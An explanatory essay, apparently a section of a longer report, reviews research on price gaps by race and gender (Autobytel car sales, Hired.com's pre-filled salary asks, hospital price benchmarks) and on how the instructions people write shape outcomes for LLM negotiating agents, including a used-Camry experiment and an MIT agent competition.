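To see whether the service helped some groups more than others, Scott Morton and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

ln(price) = α·A + γ·G + δ·(A × G) + controls + ε

A is 1 for buyers who used Autobytel and 0 for everyone else, G is the buyer's group, and ε is random noise. The group's premium is γ among buyers who did not use the service and γ + δ among those who did. For Black buyers, after adjusting for neighbourhood income and education, γ was 1.48% and δ was −1.23%, so those who used Autobytel paid a premium of 0.25%, which is small enough to be chance.

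| Extra paid | Without Autobytel | With Autobytel |
|---|---|---|
| Black buyers | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Black buyers, allowing for neighbourhood income and education | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Hispanic buyers | 2.4% | −0.2% |
| Hispanic buyers, allowing for neighbourhood income and education | 1.3% | −1.3% |
| Women, allowing for neighbourhood income and education | 0.2% | 0.1% |

(The Hispanic figures combine surnames and neighbourhoods, so they differ slightly from those above. The researchers think the −1.3% partly reflects the service's benefit to people with less money and education, whatever their ethnicity.)

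The service removed the whole gap for Hispanic buyers, but Black buyers still paid 0.8% more than white buyers, or about $190 on an average car. Judging by the standard errors, this difference is probably not due to chance, but it disappears when Black buyers are compared with white buyers from similar neighbourhoods. The 2001 abstract says that minority users paid nearly the same as whites "irrespective of their income, education, and search costs". The journal version, *Consumer Information and Discrimination* (Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2003), makes the more careful claim that they paid nearly the same once income, education and neighbourhood are taken into account.

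The comparison may understate what online services did, since some of the people who did not use Autobytel used one of its competitors.

### Who chose to use it

People chose whether to use Autobytel. If its Black and Hispanic users were unusually determined bargainers, they might have paid low prices in a showroom too.

The title of *Cowboys or Cowards* refers to this problem. The users could have been confident hagglers looking for another advantage, or people who wanted to avoid haggling. To find out, Zettelmeyer and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are circumstances that make someone more likely to use the service but should not affect the price in any other way. The companion study of race and gender used, for example, how many people in the buyer's city had internet access at work and how common the exact version of the car was.

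A simple comparison showed that users paid 0.9% less than other buyers. With the instruments, the estimated saving rose to between 2.2% and 2.4%, so the typical user would have paid more than average in a showroom. People who were bad at haggling seem to have known it and used the service for help. This fits a separate survey, in which people who disliked bargaining or had little time for it were more likely to shop online.

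The same method gave much weaker evidence for race. The estimated extra saving for Hispanic users was 2.9%, with a standard error of 1.8, so it could be chance, although Scott Morton and colleagues call it significant. Only 98 users came from areas that were more than 75% Black, and their estimated extra saving was 33%, which the researchers reject as unreasonable. For buyers from poorer or less educated areas, whatever their race, the estimated total savings were 5% to 7%, but the researchers think the true figure is closer to 3%.

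They also argue that the crude measure of race makes selection a less likely explanation. A prosperous Black buyer in a white suburb counts as white in these data, so such buyers can't explain the result. White residents of Black neighbourhoods could have explained it if they were better educated than their neighbours, but census data showed that they were slightly less likely to have been to college. In *A Decade of Change for the U.S. Auto Industry* (2010), Zettelmeyer calls selection implausible. However, the argument doesn't rule out selection among Black residents of Black neighbourhoods, because the better-off or more determined of them may have been the ones who went online. The gap was clearly smaller among users, but it is less certain how much of that the service caused, especially for Black buyers.

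### Cues, information and pay

Autobytel changed several things at once. The salesperson could no longer see the customer's clothes, body language or old car, although a phone call could still reveal an accent. The customer knew the invoice price and already had a quote. The salesperson may also have earned more by selling another car than by holding out for a higher price on this one.

Of the possible explanations for the savings, information has the best evidence. In *Cowboys or Cowards*, people who had requested a quote for the model they eventually bought paid about 1% less than showroom customers, while those who had requested a quote for a different model paid 0.5% less. If the savings came only from differences in who shops online, the two groups should have saved about the same. Some users took what they had learned to another dealer, and they paid $32 less on average than those who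 bought from the dealer Autobytel had chosen. The quote seems to have served as an outside option that buyers could use when bargaining with other dealers.

Zettelmeyer also describes a natural experiment that isolates the effect of what the buyer knows. Car manufacturers sometimes give customers advertised rebates and sometimes give dealers unadvertised discounts. Either payment increases the surplus, which the buyer and dealer can divide however they like. Customers ended up with about 80% of the advertised rebates but only 35% of the discounts they had not heard about. Not knowing about the discount cost them $500 on an average promotion.

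The effect of the missing cues is harder to measure because no comparison removed only those cues. The effect of sales pay is uncertain because many dealers ignored the rules. If Autobytel's salespeople had charged everyone the same price, the race gap would have disappeared, but Scott Morton and colleagues found only one dealer who seemed to do so. Prices did vary less online, however. The researchers examined the 30 largest groups of sales, each covering one model sold by one dealer in one quarter. In 22 of them, the dealer's margin varied less among Autobytel customers than among other buyers.

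### Were the dealers pricing by race?

Autobytel gave dealers each customer's name and address, and most dealers spoke to the customer by phone. Salespeople could often guess the customer's race, yet the price gap between white and minority buyers nearly disappeared. Scott Morton and colleagues infer that dealers were not basing prices on race at all. On their view, minority buyers paid more in showrooms because they had less information and fewer chances to shop around, and dealers would have charged a white customer in that position just as much.

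This is hard to reconcile with the Chicago audit, in which dealers quoted Black testers higher prices than white men who followed the same script. The purchase data contain only final prices, not offers, and Scott Morton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected unequal treatment directly.

Controlling for more facts about the buyers does not settle the question either. If a dealer uses race to guess whether a customer has a car to shop around in, controlling for car ownership will shrink the measured race gap, even though the dealer was judging by race. Scott Morton and colleagues quote Hylton and Rougeau, who made this point about discrimination in lending.

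We also can't conclude from equal online prices that race had no effect in the showroom. A dealer who uses race to guess how much a customer knows has little reason to do so when the customer comes from a website that lists invoice prices. We would therefore expect the gap to disappear online under statistical discrimination too, as with the taxi fares in Lima. The researchers also admit in a footnote that some dealers may have discriminated while Autobytel's did not.

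A finding in another version of the study, *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2002), suggests that dealers judged people by their group. People from areas with many high-school dropouts paid relatively high prices at dealerships that mostly served such areas, and relatively low prices at dealerships with better-educated customers. Dealers may have set prices according to how well informed they expected their usual customers to be, although the people who went to the second kind of dealership may have been better educated than their neighbours. The abstract of the 2003 journal version omits the earlier claim that there was "no evidence of statistical race discrimination".

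Timing may help explain why the two studies' results differ. The Chicago testers revealed what they knew only after the dealer had named a price, whereas dealers quoting a price to Autobytel's customers already knew they were informed. Those customers also had the backing of Autobytel's contract and perhaps dealt with a salesperson who was paid per car sold.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI buyer agent can easily reproduce the information-based parts of Autobytel's service, and it can contact more than one dealer per request. If people again use such help because they dislike haggling, most of the benefits should go to those who now get bad deals.

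The agent would have to bargain over the whole transaction. Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva Risso (2000), in *Internet Car Retailing*, found that dealers paid online customers less for their trade-ins, although these customers still came out ahead overall. An agent told to minimise the price of the new car could miss this loss.

Autobytel's power over dealers is harder to copy. An agent acting for one buyer can't threaten to send the next hundred customers elsewhere. A company that runs agents for millions of people could, if it tracked how dealers treated its users and was willing to act on that information. It might also take money from dealers, as Autobytel did. Autobytel's users still saved money, but the service needed sales to keep its dealers, and a company that earned more from higher prices would have different incentives.

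Sellers have changed as well. In 1999 a dealer could have looked up the average income in a customer's postcode or bought marketing data on the customer. Scott Morton and colleagues suggest in the 2002 version that dealers may have held back because they feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or were used to relying on a salesperson's judgement. A seller's software can now get this information instantly. Autobytel's customers also dealt with a human salesperson, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if an automated negotiator had answered their requests.

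The savings persisted as referral services became more common. According to *How Much Is That Civic Online*, the same researchers found savings of about 2% both in 1999, when about 12% of car shoppers used these services, and in 2002, when 58% did. But online shopping did not make car prices equal. Chandra and colleagues found large price differences in data from 2002 to 2006, when the services were already common. The gender gap in internet use did not grow with age, so a lack of internet access cannot fully explain why older women paid the most.

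In 1999 access did matter for the race gap. In neighbourhoods where more than three-quarters of residents were Black or Hispanic, only 1% of buyers used Autobytel, compared with 3.1% of buyers overall. Scott Morton and colleagues warn that the people with the most to gain were the least likely to be online. A Black user saved about 1.8% and a white user about 0.6%, but at those rates of use, the saving averaged over all buyers was about 0.02% of the price for both groups. The service therefore left the gap between the groups as a whole almost unchanged, even though it nearly closed the gap among its users.

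## A job site that filled in the salary request, and hospitals that saw each other's prices

Autobytel changed several things about buying a car at once, and few Black or Hispanic buyers used it. In mid-2018 the American recruitment site Hired.com made a single change to a form. The box where job candidates typed the salary they wanted had been empty, and the site began filling it in with a typical figure, which they could overwrite. Among the software engineers who saw the new form, the gap between what women and men asked for disappeared, and so did the gap in what employers offered them. A few years earlier, hundreds of American hospitals had gained access to a database of what other hospitals paid for the same supplies. In both cases people still negotiated for themselves, so the results show what a reference number can do without a better negotiator.

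### What women and men asked for

On Hired.com, which mainly serves software engineers and other technology workers, firms apply to candidates. Each candidate posts a standard résumé and the base salary they want, known as the ask. To request an interview, a firm must send a bid, the salary at which it would be willing to hire the candidate. The firm hasn't yet spoken to the candidate, so it can base the bid only on the résumé and the ask. The bid isn't binding, and the firm names a final salary after the interviews.

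Roussille (2024) analysed 113,777 candidates, 463,860 bids and 7,582 final offers in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*. The ask is an opening offer rather than a reservation price, since candidates accepted 49% of interview requests with bids below their ask. But it seemed to influence bids greatly, as 77% of them were identical to the ask.

| How much less women asked for or got | All candidates | Similar résumés | Similar résumés and the same ask |
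|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 6.6% | 2.9% | |
| Employers' bids | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Final offers | 4.8% | 1.4% | −0.9% |

The 2.9% gap between the salaries women and men asked for amounts to $3,830 a year. It was close to zero among people with up to six years of experience and reached 5.4% among those with 15 to 20 years. Women and men who asked for the same salary received almost the same bids, and asking for more raised the bids they received equally.

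This doesn't prove that low asks caused low bids. People with more than 15 years of experience in their occupation got bids about 34% higher than beginners, but only 3% higher than beginners who asked for the same salary. Experienced people don't get higher bids only because they ask for more. Their asks and bids both reflect what they are worth to employers. Similarly, women's lower asks could have reflected something in their résumés that firms noticed and Roussille's controls missed.

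### From an empty box to a median

The figure in the box was the median bid over the past 12 months for people with the same job title, experience and preferred location. Candidates had previously seen only a chart of salaries in $10,000 bands, with no median. Hired.com did not announce the change or tell the firms about it. Firms saw only that some candidates had started asking for more, so the change could be used to test whether the ask itself affects the bid.

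The site showed the median only where it had enough data, and it kept no record of who did not see it, so Roussille had no comparison group. She studied software engineers in San Francisco, all of whom saw the median after the change. She compared 43,368 profiles from before and after the change, a design called an interrupted time series. She used the same kind of equation as the Autobytel study, with controls for the résumé, the time of year and any steady trend.

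Before the change, women asked for 2.9% less than men with similar résumés, and afterwards they asked for 0.6% more. Women raised their salary requests by 3.2%, while men barely changed theirs.

Firms then bid more for women. The gap in bids fell from 2.5% to −0.3%. Roussille estimates that each 1% increase in the ask raised bids by about 0.9%. The gap in final offers also fell, from 1.8% to about zero, but this estimate comes from only 2,476 offers and could easily be due to chance.

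Women do not seem to have lost interviews by asking for more. The number of bids they received rose by 0.19 relative to men, against an average of 4.8, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55. The evidence on hiring is less precise. About 9% of candidates received a final offer, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.1 percentage points for women relative to men, or about one offer in eight, to a rise of 2.4 points.

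The study had no comparison group, so some other event in mid-2018 could explain the results. But judging by their résumés, the candidates who joined before and after the change should have had the same gender gap in asks. The gap also closed at every level of experience, and it fell most among the most experienced candidates, where it had been widest. An unrelated event would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

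### Whose prices fell at the hospitals

Grennan and Swanson (2020), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, studied hospitals that joined a price database run by the ECRI Institute, a non-profit research organisation, between 2009 and 2014. Hospitals could log in to see how much they would have saved in the past year at the average or lowest price other members paid. The 508 facilities in the main analysis paid an average of $1,615 per drug-coated coronary stent, with a standard deviation of $164. Buying in bulk explained little of this variation. The 10% of hospitals that bought the most stents paid 7% less than the 10% that bought the fewest.

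New members handed over records of their purchases from the 12 months before they joined. Because hospitals joined at different times, Grennan and Swanson could compare the change in a new member's prices with the change over the same months at hospitals that had joined earlier or would join later. On average, access to the database lowered prices by only $3, which could be chance. The average hides a clear pattern:

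| What the hospital had paid for the brand, compared with other hospitals | Change in price, small purchases | Change in price, large purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −$4 | −$11 |
| Second fifth | +$9 | $0 |
| Middle fifth | +$9 | $0 |
| Fourth fifth | +$5 | −$9 |
| Highest fifth | −$17 | −$71 |

Only the two figures in the bottom row are statistically significant. The price for the highest fifth as a whole fell by $27. The spread narrowed because the highest prices came down. The standard deviation fell by 3.7% for small purchases and by 6.4% for large ones.

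If unusually high prices had fallen only because extreme prices tend to return to the average, unusually low prices should have risen too, but for stents they did not. The highest prices also were not already falling in the six months before hospitals joined.

The savings took time because hospitals had contracts. They renegotiated a price in only 9% of the months in which they bought a brand. When hospitals in the highest fifth renegotiated, the database lowered their price by about $76. One year after these hospitals joined, their estimated saving had reached $96.

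Grennan and Swanson examined 52 product categories in all and found similar but smaller effects for many of the others. On large purchases at high prices, hospitals saved 3.9% for implants such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6% for basic goods such as surgical gloves.

### Better information or harder bargaining

The database could have lowered prices in two ways. It may have shown the hospitals' negotiators how far a supplier would come down. Or the negotiators may have already known this but made little effort, and the database let their managers find out.

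To show how ignorance can keep prices high, Grennan and Swanson use a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which buyer and seller take turns making offers. Each has a patience value between 0 and 1, written δB for the buyer and δS for the seller, and a more patient party loses less by waiting. If the buyer makes the first offer, the buyer's bargaining share is

β = (1 − δS) / (1 − δB × δS)

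Suppose a supplier would accept as little as $1,000 for a stent, the hospital would pay up to $2,000, and δB is 0.9. Against a patient supplier, with δS = 0.95, the hospital gets 34% of the surplus and pays $1,655. Against an impatient one, with δS = 0.8, it gets 71% and pays $1,286. If the hospital doesn't know which kind it faces but expects a patient supplier, it offers $1,655. An impatient supplier accepts, and the hospital can't tell from the negotiation that it has paid almost $370 too much. It can find out by seeing that other hospitals pay less. A hospital that already pays the low price learns nothing useful from the comparison, which fits the pattern in the table.

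New brands of stent made it possible to separate the effect of information from the effect of effort. When a brand comes out, members of the database negotiate a price within a month or two, but it takes about six months for enough other hospitals' prices to appear. Until then, a member's negotiators have no prices to compare, but they know their managers will be able to judge them later. If the prospect of being judged makes them bargain harder, members should pay less than non-members from the start. If information matters, members' prices should fall once the data arrive.

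In the highest fifth, prices fell by $30 once the data arrived. Membership alone, before the data arrived, had no clear effect (the estimate was a $13 increase, with a standard error of $18). This is also some evidence against the possibility that prices fell because hospitals were improving their purchasing in other ways when they joined, since lasting improvements would have lowered members' prices from the start. Some versions of the analysis with looser controls found an effect of membership alone, so harder bargaining may have played a part.

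This is encouraging for AI agents, since software can give information to anyone, including people who bargain for themselves and don't answer to a manager. It also suggests that some of what Grennan called bargaining ability in an earlier study of stents is knowledge of prices. Like a hospital manager, someone who delegates to an agent can't easily tell whether it bargained well, but can check its result against the prices other people paid.

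### Why a shared number narrows the differences

The two numbers worked differently. The median on Hired.com was an anchor, a figure from which people adjust up or down. Roussille suggests that candidates guess the typical salary, then ask for more or less depending on how good they think they are. Suppose a woman believes that the median is $126,000 and that she is worth 5% more than a typical candidate. She asks for $132,300. If the site tells her that the median is $130,000, she asks for $136,500. If this is right, the gender gap closed because women had underestimated the median.

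Candidates still differed in how good they thought they were, so the spread of asks within each gender largely remained. Asks did not cluster at the suggested figure, as they would have if many people had left it in the box. Roussille takes this as a sign that women used the median as information about salaries and not just as a guide to what was acceptable to ask for, though she has no definitive evidence.

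Hospitals that were paying more than others used the benchmark to demand a lower price, and those paying less ignored it. The highest prices fell, which narrowed the spread but left the average almost unchanged.

An AI agent could rely on a benchmark much more heavily than people do. If people give a shared number m a weight w, and their own guess the remaining weight, then

ask = w × m + (1 − w) × own guess

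Both the group gap and the standard deviation of asks shrink to 1 − w times their former size. If an agent always opens at the benchmark, w is 1, and people who share that benchmark all ask for the same amount, even if their skills differ.

A benchmark can therefore narrow some pay gaps and widen others, depending on who shares it. Hired.com's median varied with experience but not with education. After the change, people with a bachelor's degree went from asking for about 6% more than people who had only finished high school to asking for 4% more. But people with 10 to 15 years of experience went from asking for about 36% more than beginners to asking for 49% more.

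An agent's default opening offer should therefore reflect qualifications that employers pay for, but not gender, race, or proxies for them. The user's previous salary is a poor starting point because it carries any earlier underpayment into the next job. A chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women would reopen the gap that filling in the median closed.

### When the benchmark is too low

Because most bids on Hired.com matched the ask, the median bid largely reflected what earlier candidates had asked for. More than 80% of those candidates were men, so women saw a figure based mostly on men's requests. In an occupation where most candidates are women who ask for too little, filling in the salary request the same way could lead men to ask for too little as well, which would close the gender gap to employers' benefit.

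Agents could also push a benchmark down over time. If each year every agent asked for the previous year's median and employers bid 2% below it, the median would be almost 10% lower after five years. For buyers, the danger is that the benchmark pushes prices up, as when the repair shops quoted more to callers who mentioned a higher price.

Benchmarks taken from past deals also leave the gap between the two sides unchanged. *Within-Hospital Price Gaps Across National Insurers* reports that in 2022, American hospitals' prices for privately insured patients averaged 254% of what Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, paid for the same services. An insurer that paid the average price would still pay about two and a half times Medicare's rate. A growing number of employers are therefore considering a benchmark from outside the negotiations, such as 200% of Medicare's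 rate. If they set it too low, hospitals could run into financial trouble or patients could lose access to care.

A job seeker's agent could open by asking for more than the median. On Hired.com, candidates who asked for more received more bids until their ask was about 16% above what their résumés would predict, and fewer beyond that. Roussille attributes this to firms taking a high ask as a sign of quality, but the finding is a correlation. The women who saw the median raised their asks by only a few per cent, at a time when technology firms were short of staff. Roussille also cites laboratory experiments by Exley and colleagues in which pushing women to negotiate could leave them worse off. The evidence supports a default modestly above the median when workers are scarce, but not a large increase or the same increase in every market.

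### When the other side holds firmer

A supplier that gives one hospital a low price may have to offer the same price to other hospitals that see it. This gives the supplier a reason to refuse, so transparency could hurt the hospitals that used to get the best deals. Grennan and Swanson looked for this effect and found no sign of it for stents. For implants in general, the lowest prices rose by 1.4%, but they fell by 0.7% when the analysis allowed hospitals that paid low prices to have their own price trends. The database covered only about 17% of American hospitals. Grennan and Swanson caution that if everyone could see the prices, suppliers might respond more strongly and might find it easier to collude.

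Since 2016, Dutch health insurers have had to publish the prices they negotiate with hospitals for treatments costing up to €885. *Price transparency in the Dutch market-based health care system* (Franken, Douven and colleagues, 2025) followed 205 of these treatments at two large insurers. On average, the standard deviation of an insurer's prices for a treatment fell from 19.3% of the mean price in 2016 to 13.8% in 2022, a drop of 29%. Average prices rose by 7.4%, much less than general inflation of 20%, so hospitals do not seem to have insisted on higher prices. But the study has no comparison group, and it includes only treatments that stayed below €885 at every hospital, so it may leave out some whose prices rose sharply.

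Transparency has most clearly hurt the people it was meant to help when it was applied to pay. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) models an employer who refuses to pay one worker well because the others would then renegotiate. If one of ten equally paid workers asks for $10,000 more, a secret raise costs the employer $10,000, but a public one could cost $100,000. The employer can therefore refuse credibly, and the worker has to settle for less.

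Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested this with American state laws that protect workers who ask colleagues about their pay. The laws lowered wages by about 2% overall, and by less where individual workers had little bargaining power to lose, such as under a collective agreement. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), an earlier version of the research, examined online markets for temporary work. Under transparency, pay was more equal among workers but also lower, and employers' profits rose by 27% in a field experiment.

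On Hired.com, average bids did not fall after the change. One likely reason is that the median combined bids from many firms, so a firm that paid one engineer well hardly affected the figure other candidates saw. Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, a summary of the research on state laws, attributes the lower wages under those laws to negotiations that affect each other within one firm, and suggests that publishing salaries across firms might instead strengthen workers' bargaining position.

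### Which records an agent should use

An agent is therefore safer using medians or ranges from many sellers than a list of one seller's deals. If a company runs agents for thousands of car buyers and tells each of them the lowest price one dealer has accepted, that dealer has a strong reason to refuse them all a low price. The company could avoid this by pooling prices from many dealers, as Hired.com pooled bids from many firms. Or it could accept the problem and rely on its power to send customers elsewhere, as Autobytel did.

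Public price records will not help everyone equally. American hospitals have had to publish their negotiated prices since 2021, with fines of up to $2 million a year for those that don't, but *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* reports that compliance is still uneven and may be worse at hospitals with fewer resources. An agent that bargains from published prices would have less information where sellers don't publish them.

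Where price records exist, agents may help most with purchases that people now neglect. Hospitals that had been paying high prices saved $71 per stent on brands they bought in large numbers and $17 on the rest, probably because their staff had time to pursue only the largest savings. Grennan and Swanson expect better technology to make price information easier to use. An agent could check the price of every item a hospital buys, although it might still have to wait for a contract to expire before negotiating a lower price.

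## A used-car market where people wrote their agents' instructions

A suggested salary or a list of other hospitals' prices helps people who still do their own negotiating. People who use an AI agent have to tell it how to bargain, and some may do this better than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra set up a market for a used car to find out how much the results depend on the instructions people write.

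In the Chicago audit, Ayres and Siegelman gave all their testers the same script, and the dealers could see who was using it. Imas, Lee and Misra instead let people write their own agents' instructions, and the agents on the other side knew nothing about the writers. Any difference in results between women and men, or between shy and bold people, therefore had to come through the text.

### Two playbooks for one Camry

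Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for an agent buying the car and one for an agent selling it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry LE in the Chicago area with 45,000 miles, no reported accidents and a guide price of $18,000 to $22,000. The seller could trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. These amounts were the reservation prices, which left $4,000 to divide. If the agents failed to agree, neither side earned anything.

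Participants saw examples of good and bad playbooks, and the researchers told them theirs should also work if the numbers changed. They could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was the average surplus their buyer and seller agents won, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents won half the surplus in both roles earned $2, and winning another $1,000 per car added only $1, so some participants may not have tried very hard.

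The agents all ran on the same model, and each buyer agent bargained with seller agents written by many people. A separate group of participants bargained with each other in real time over the same car, each as either buyer or seller. Their pay also depended on the surplus they won.

The most detailed figures come from a secondary account, eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. It reports 299 participants in the agent market, 304 in the human group, and a maximum of 12 rounds per negotiation between agents. Its figures deserve more caution than those in the researchers' own abstract and slides, because eLLMo sells simulated shoppers and has a commercial reason to stress how much instructions matter.

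### Separating the author from chance

In an ordinary car market, people pay different prices partly because they want different things. A buyer who needs a car by Monday, for example, may pay more than one who enjoys haggling and has all month. In this experiment, everyone had the same goal and the same facts, and every agent ran on the same model, so prices could differ only because of the text of the playbooks or the model's own randomness. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same two playbooks can lead to $19,600 one time and $20,300 the next.

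If chance were the only source, a buyer agent that did well against one seller agent would do no better than average against the next. To check this, researchers can estimate a fixed effect for each author, much as Ayres and Siegelman did for each pair of visits:

price(i, j) = constant + B(i) + S(j) + ε(i, j)

B(i) is how much more or less than average the buyer agent written by person i pays across all its negotiations. S(j) is how much more or less than average the seller agent written by person j receives across all its negotiations, and ε is the remainder.

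Suppose Clara's buyer agent pays $19,000 to one seller agent and $20,000 to another, while David's pays $20,000 and $21,000. David's agent pays $1,000 more each time, so in the equation the difference counts as an effect of the two buyers' playbooks. If Clara's agent had instead paid $19,000 and $21,000, and David's $20,000 both times, their averages would have been equal and neither playbook would count as better. The remainder ε includes both chance and any effect specific to one pairing of playbooks, so the author effects may understate how much the text matters.

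According to eLLMo, the identities of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. Fixed effects for these writers would explain some variation even if outcomes were random, but less than 1% if each of the 299 buyer agents negotiated with everyone else's seller agent, which would make about 89,000 pairings.

### A spread at least as wide as among people

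Outcomes did not become more alike when agents negotiated, though many people expect a shared model to have that effect because everyone in effect hires the same negotiator. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* reports "if anything, greater dispersion" among agents than among people, and Imas's slides describe the human spread as "similar, if not smaller". eLLMo puts the extra variance at 16.5%, which corresponds to a standard deviation about 8% higher. If people's prices had a standard deviation of $1,000, agents' prices would have one of about $1,080. The safest conclusion is that the agents did not narrow the spread, since the evidence that they widened it is weaker.

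Even if agents produced the same spread of outcomes as human bargaining, that spread could be worse for some people. Luck tends to even out over many purchases, but an agent with weak instructions keeps making the same mistakes until someone rewrites them. Each person in the human group bargained with only one partner, so the results do not show how much of the human spread came from luck, such as meeting a stubborn partner, and how much came from lasting differences between people.

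In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas*, Imas attributes the extra spread in agents' prices to a missing social norm. He said people often agree to split the difference, which keeps their prices close together, while agents did so only if instructed to. According to eLLMo, about 35% of deals between people divided the surplus equally, compared with 14% of deals between agents.

By a rough calculation, the agents' smaller share of even splits could explain the whole increase in variance. If outcomes centre on an even split and uneven deals vary by the same amount in both groups, the agents' variance should be about 32% higher, because 86% of their deals were uneven, compared with 65% of people's. The reported increase is half that. On these figures, the agents' uneven deals were somewhat closer to an even split than people's.

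However, the model's own tendencies may also push prices away from the middle. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that the models tended to fix on prices near one end of the range acceptable to both sides, whatever their bargaining position. An agent told to split the difference would avoid this, and if both sides used such agents, most of the spread would disappear. But the user would have to trust the other side's figures. In the Camry market everyone knew the two outside options, whereas a real seller can exaggerate what someone else has offered.

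### What predicts a good result

The researchers also tried to predict results from facts about the people who wrote the playbooks and from the playbooks' text. They converted the text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings.

| Used to predict the result | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the playbooks (eLLMo's figure) | about 73% |
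| The text of the playbooks, as embeddings | about 63% |
| The authors' measured traits | about 17% |

The traits included age and gender, personality, attitudes to risk and waiting, and experience of negotiating. If the three percentages are shares of the same total, the playbook's text accounts for most of what is explained by knowing who wrote it, and the traits account for less than a quarter. This makes sense because two people with the same personality can write very different playbooks. A user's age, gender and personality alone would therefore be a poor guide to that user's results, and the playbook would be a much better one. A seller's AI that could infer the buyer's playbook from the first few messages would have a considerable advantage.

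Traits still mattered, although the agents had no information about them. Misra's theory, which Imas outlined to Empiricrafting, is that a language model uses the facts that affect the task, such as a budget of $10,000, but the rest of the text also influences what kind of character it plays. An ordinary algorithm would use only the facts. An apologetic author may therefore get an accommodating agent without asking for one.

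eLLMo reports that women selling the car did worse than men in the human group, but seller agents did better when women wrote their instructions than when men did. This fits the researchers' abstract, which mentions that effects of gender and personality were "sometimes reversed" when agents took over.

Whether agents made the market more equal depends partly on the size of the two gender gaps. If men had been $300 ahead, for example, the gap would have narrowed if women were now $100 ahead but widened if they were now $500 ahead. Neither the abstract nor eLLMo gives the size of either gap.

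The reversal may have occurred because writing "hold out for $21,000" takes less nerve than insisting on it while another person waits for an answer. Imas also told Empiricrafting about a study, still running when he spoke, in which people who programmed an agent to make choices for them gave it the preferences they wished they had instead of their own. If people do the same in bargaining, those who give in easily may tell their agents to bargain as firmly as they wish they could. Nobody has yet tested either explanation against the Camry results.

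### Is machine fluency a skill?

Imas, Lee and Misra suggest that the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own objective, which they call machine fluency, may become a new source of inequality. But large differences between the people who write the instructions do not prove that some are more skilled at it than others.

If 300 people each drew a playbook from a hat, and some playbooks were better than others, the fixed effects would attribute much of the variation in results to the people, even though chance decided who got which playbook. The same problem arises when each person writes one playbook per role, because the equation cannot distinguish a good author from an average author who happened to write a good playbook that day.

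Descriptions of what "machine fluency" covers also differ. eLLMo describes it as the 83% of the variation that the traits of the people writing the instructions leave unexplained. The researchers' abstract describes it as something that people's individual types predict, which is hard to reconcile with eLLMo's description. If eLLMo is right, machine fluency is a leftover category, like Grennan's measure of hospitals' bargaining ability.

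If machine fluency is a skill, someone who has it should do well again with a second playbook, a different product or a different model. The Camry market partly tests this because everyone wrote instructions for both roles, so fluent writers should have done well as both buyers and sellers. eLLMo reports that participants instructed buyer agents more effectively than seller agents, and interprets this as a sign that the skill depends on the task. But any gain for buyers is a loss for sellers, so the same result could arise if the model simply bargained too softly as a seller.

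Effort could also explain some of the differences in results. Participants could test their playbooks as often as they wanted, and someone who ran twenty simulations for a small bonus may have been more patient than skilled. Results also depend on knowledge of bargaining. Suppose a participant tells the agent to accept an even split in the last round, and it does. If a tougher strategy would have won more, the participant instructed the agent well but chose the wrong bargaining strategy.

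Research on other uses of AI does suggest that some people are consistently better at working with it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that fluent users questioned and refined what the AI gave them, while less fluent users rarely did so and had many unhelpful habits. It predicts from this that less fluent users will be less successful on all but the simplest tasks. People who read the simulated Camry negotiations and revise their playbook are working much as the fluent users did.

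There is good evidence that some instructions work much better than others, but weaker evidence that the same people will keep writing the better ones. If the gaps in outcomes come from a lasting skill, they will persist from one purchase to the next, and people who already struggle with software may lose every time. If the gaps come from chance wording, a company could remove most of them by giving everyone tested instructions.

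### When the agent follows the wrong goal

An estate agent on commission may push for a quick sale because a slightly higher price adds little to the commission. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual remedy is to change how the agent is paid. A language model earns no commission, but it may fill gaps in the user's instructions in ways the user did not intend and may never notice. Imas, Lee and Misra call this specification hazard.

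In the Camry market, a seller might write "never go below $20,000" to sound firm. If the buyer's agent then stops at $19,500, the seller's agent obeys the instruction and the deal fails, even though that price would have earned the seller $1,500 more than the trade-in value. A vague instruction can be just as costly. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent that is told to get the best deal possible and interprets this as avoiding conflict or finishing quickly.

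The seller, like a hospital that can't see what others pay, can't easily discover either mistake. Rehearsing helps, and the participants could rehearse as often as they wanted, with a known range of prices. Ordinary car buyers can't rehearse and don't know the range, so specification hazard may be worse outside the laboratory.

### A competition between negotiating styles

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger competition at MIT that shows which kinds of instructions work. People from dozens of countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the study, since published in PNAS, covers more than 180,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) discusses it alongside the Camry experiment and adds a third source of difference, the company that provides the model.

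Entrants first practised with agents that haggled over a used lamp, then submitted instructions for an unseen negotiation over a used table. After getting their results, they had five days to prepare for the main round, which 197 people entered. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The rental contract and job offer each involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with its randomness set low so that it would follow the instructions closely.

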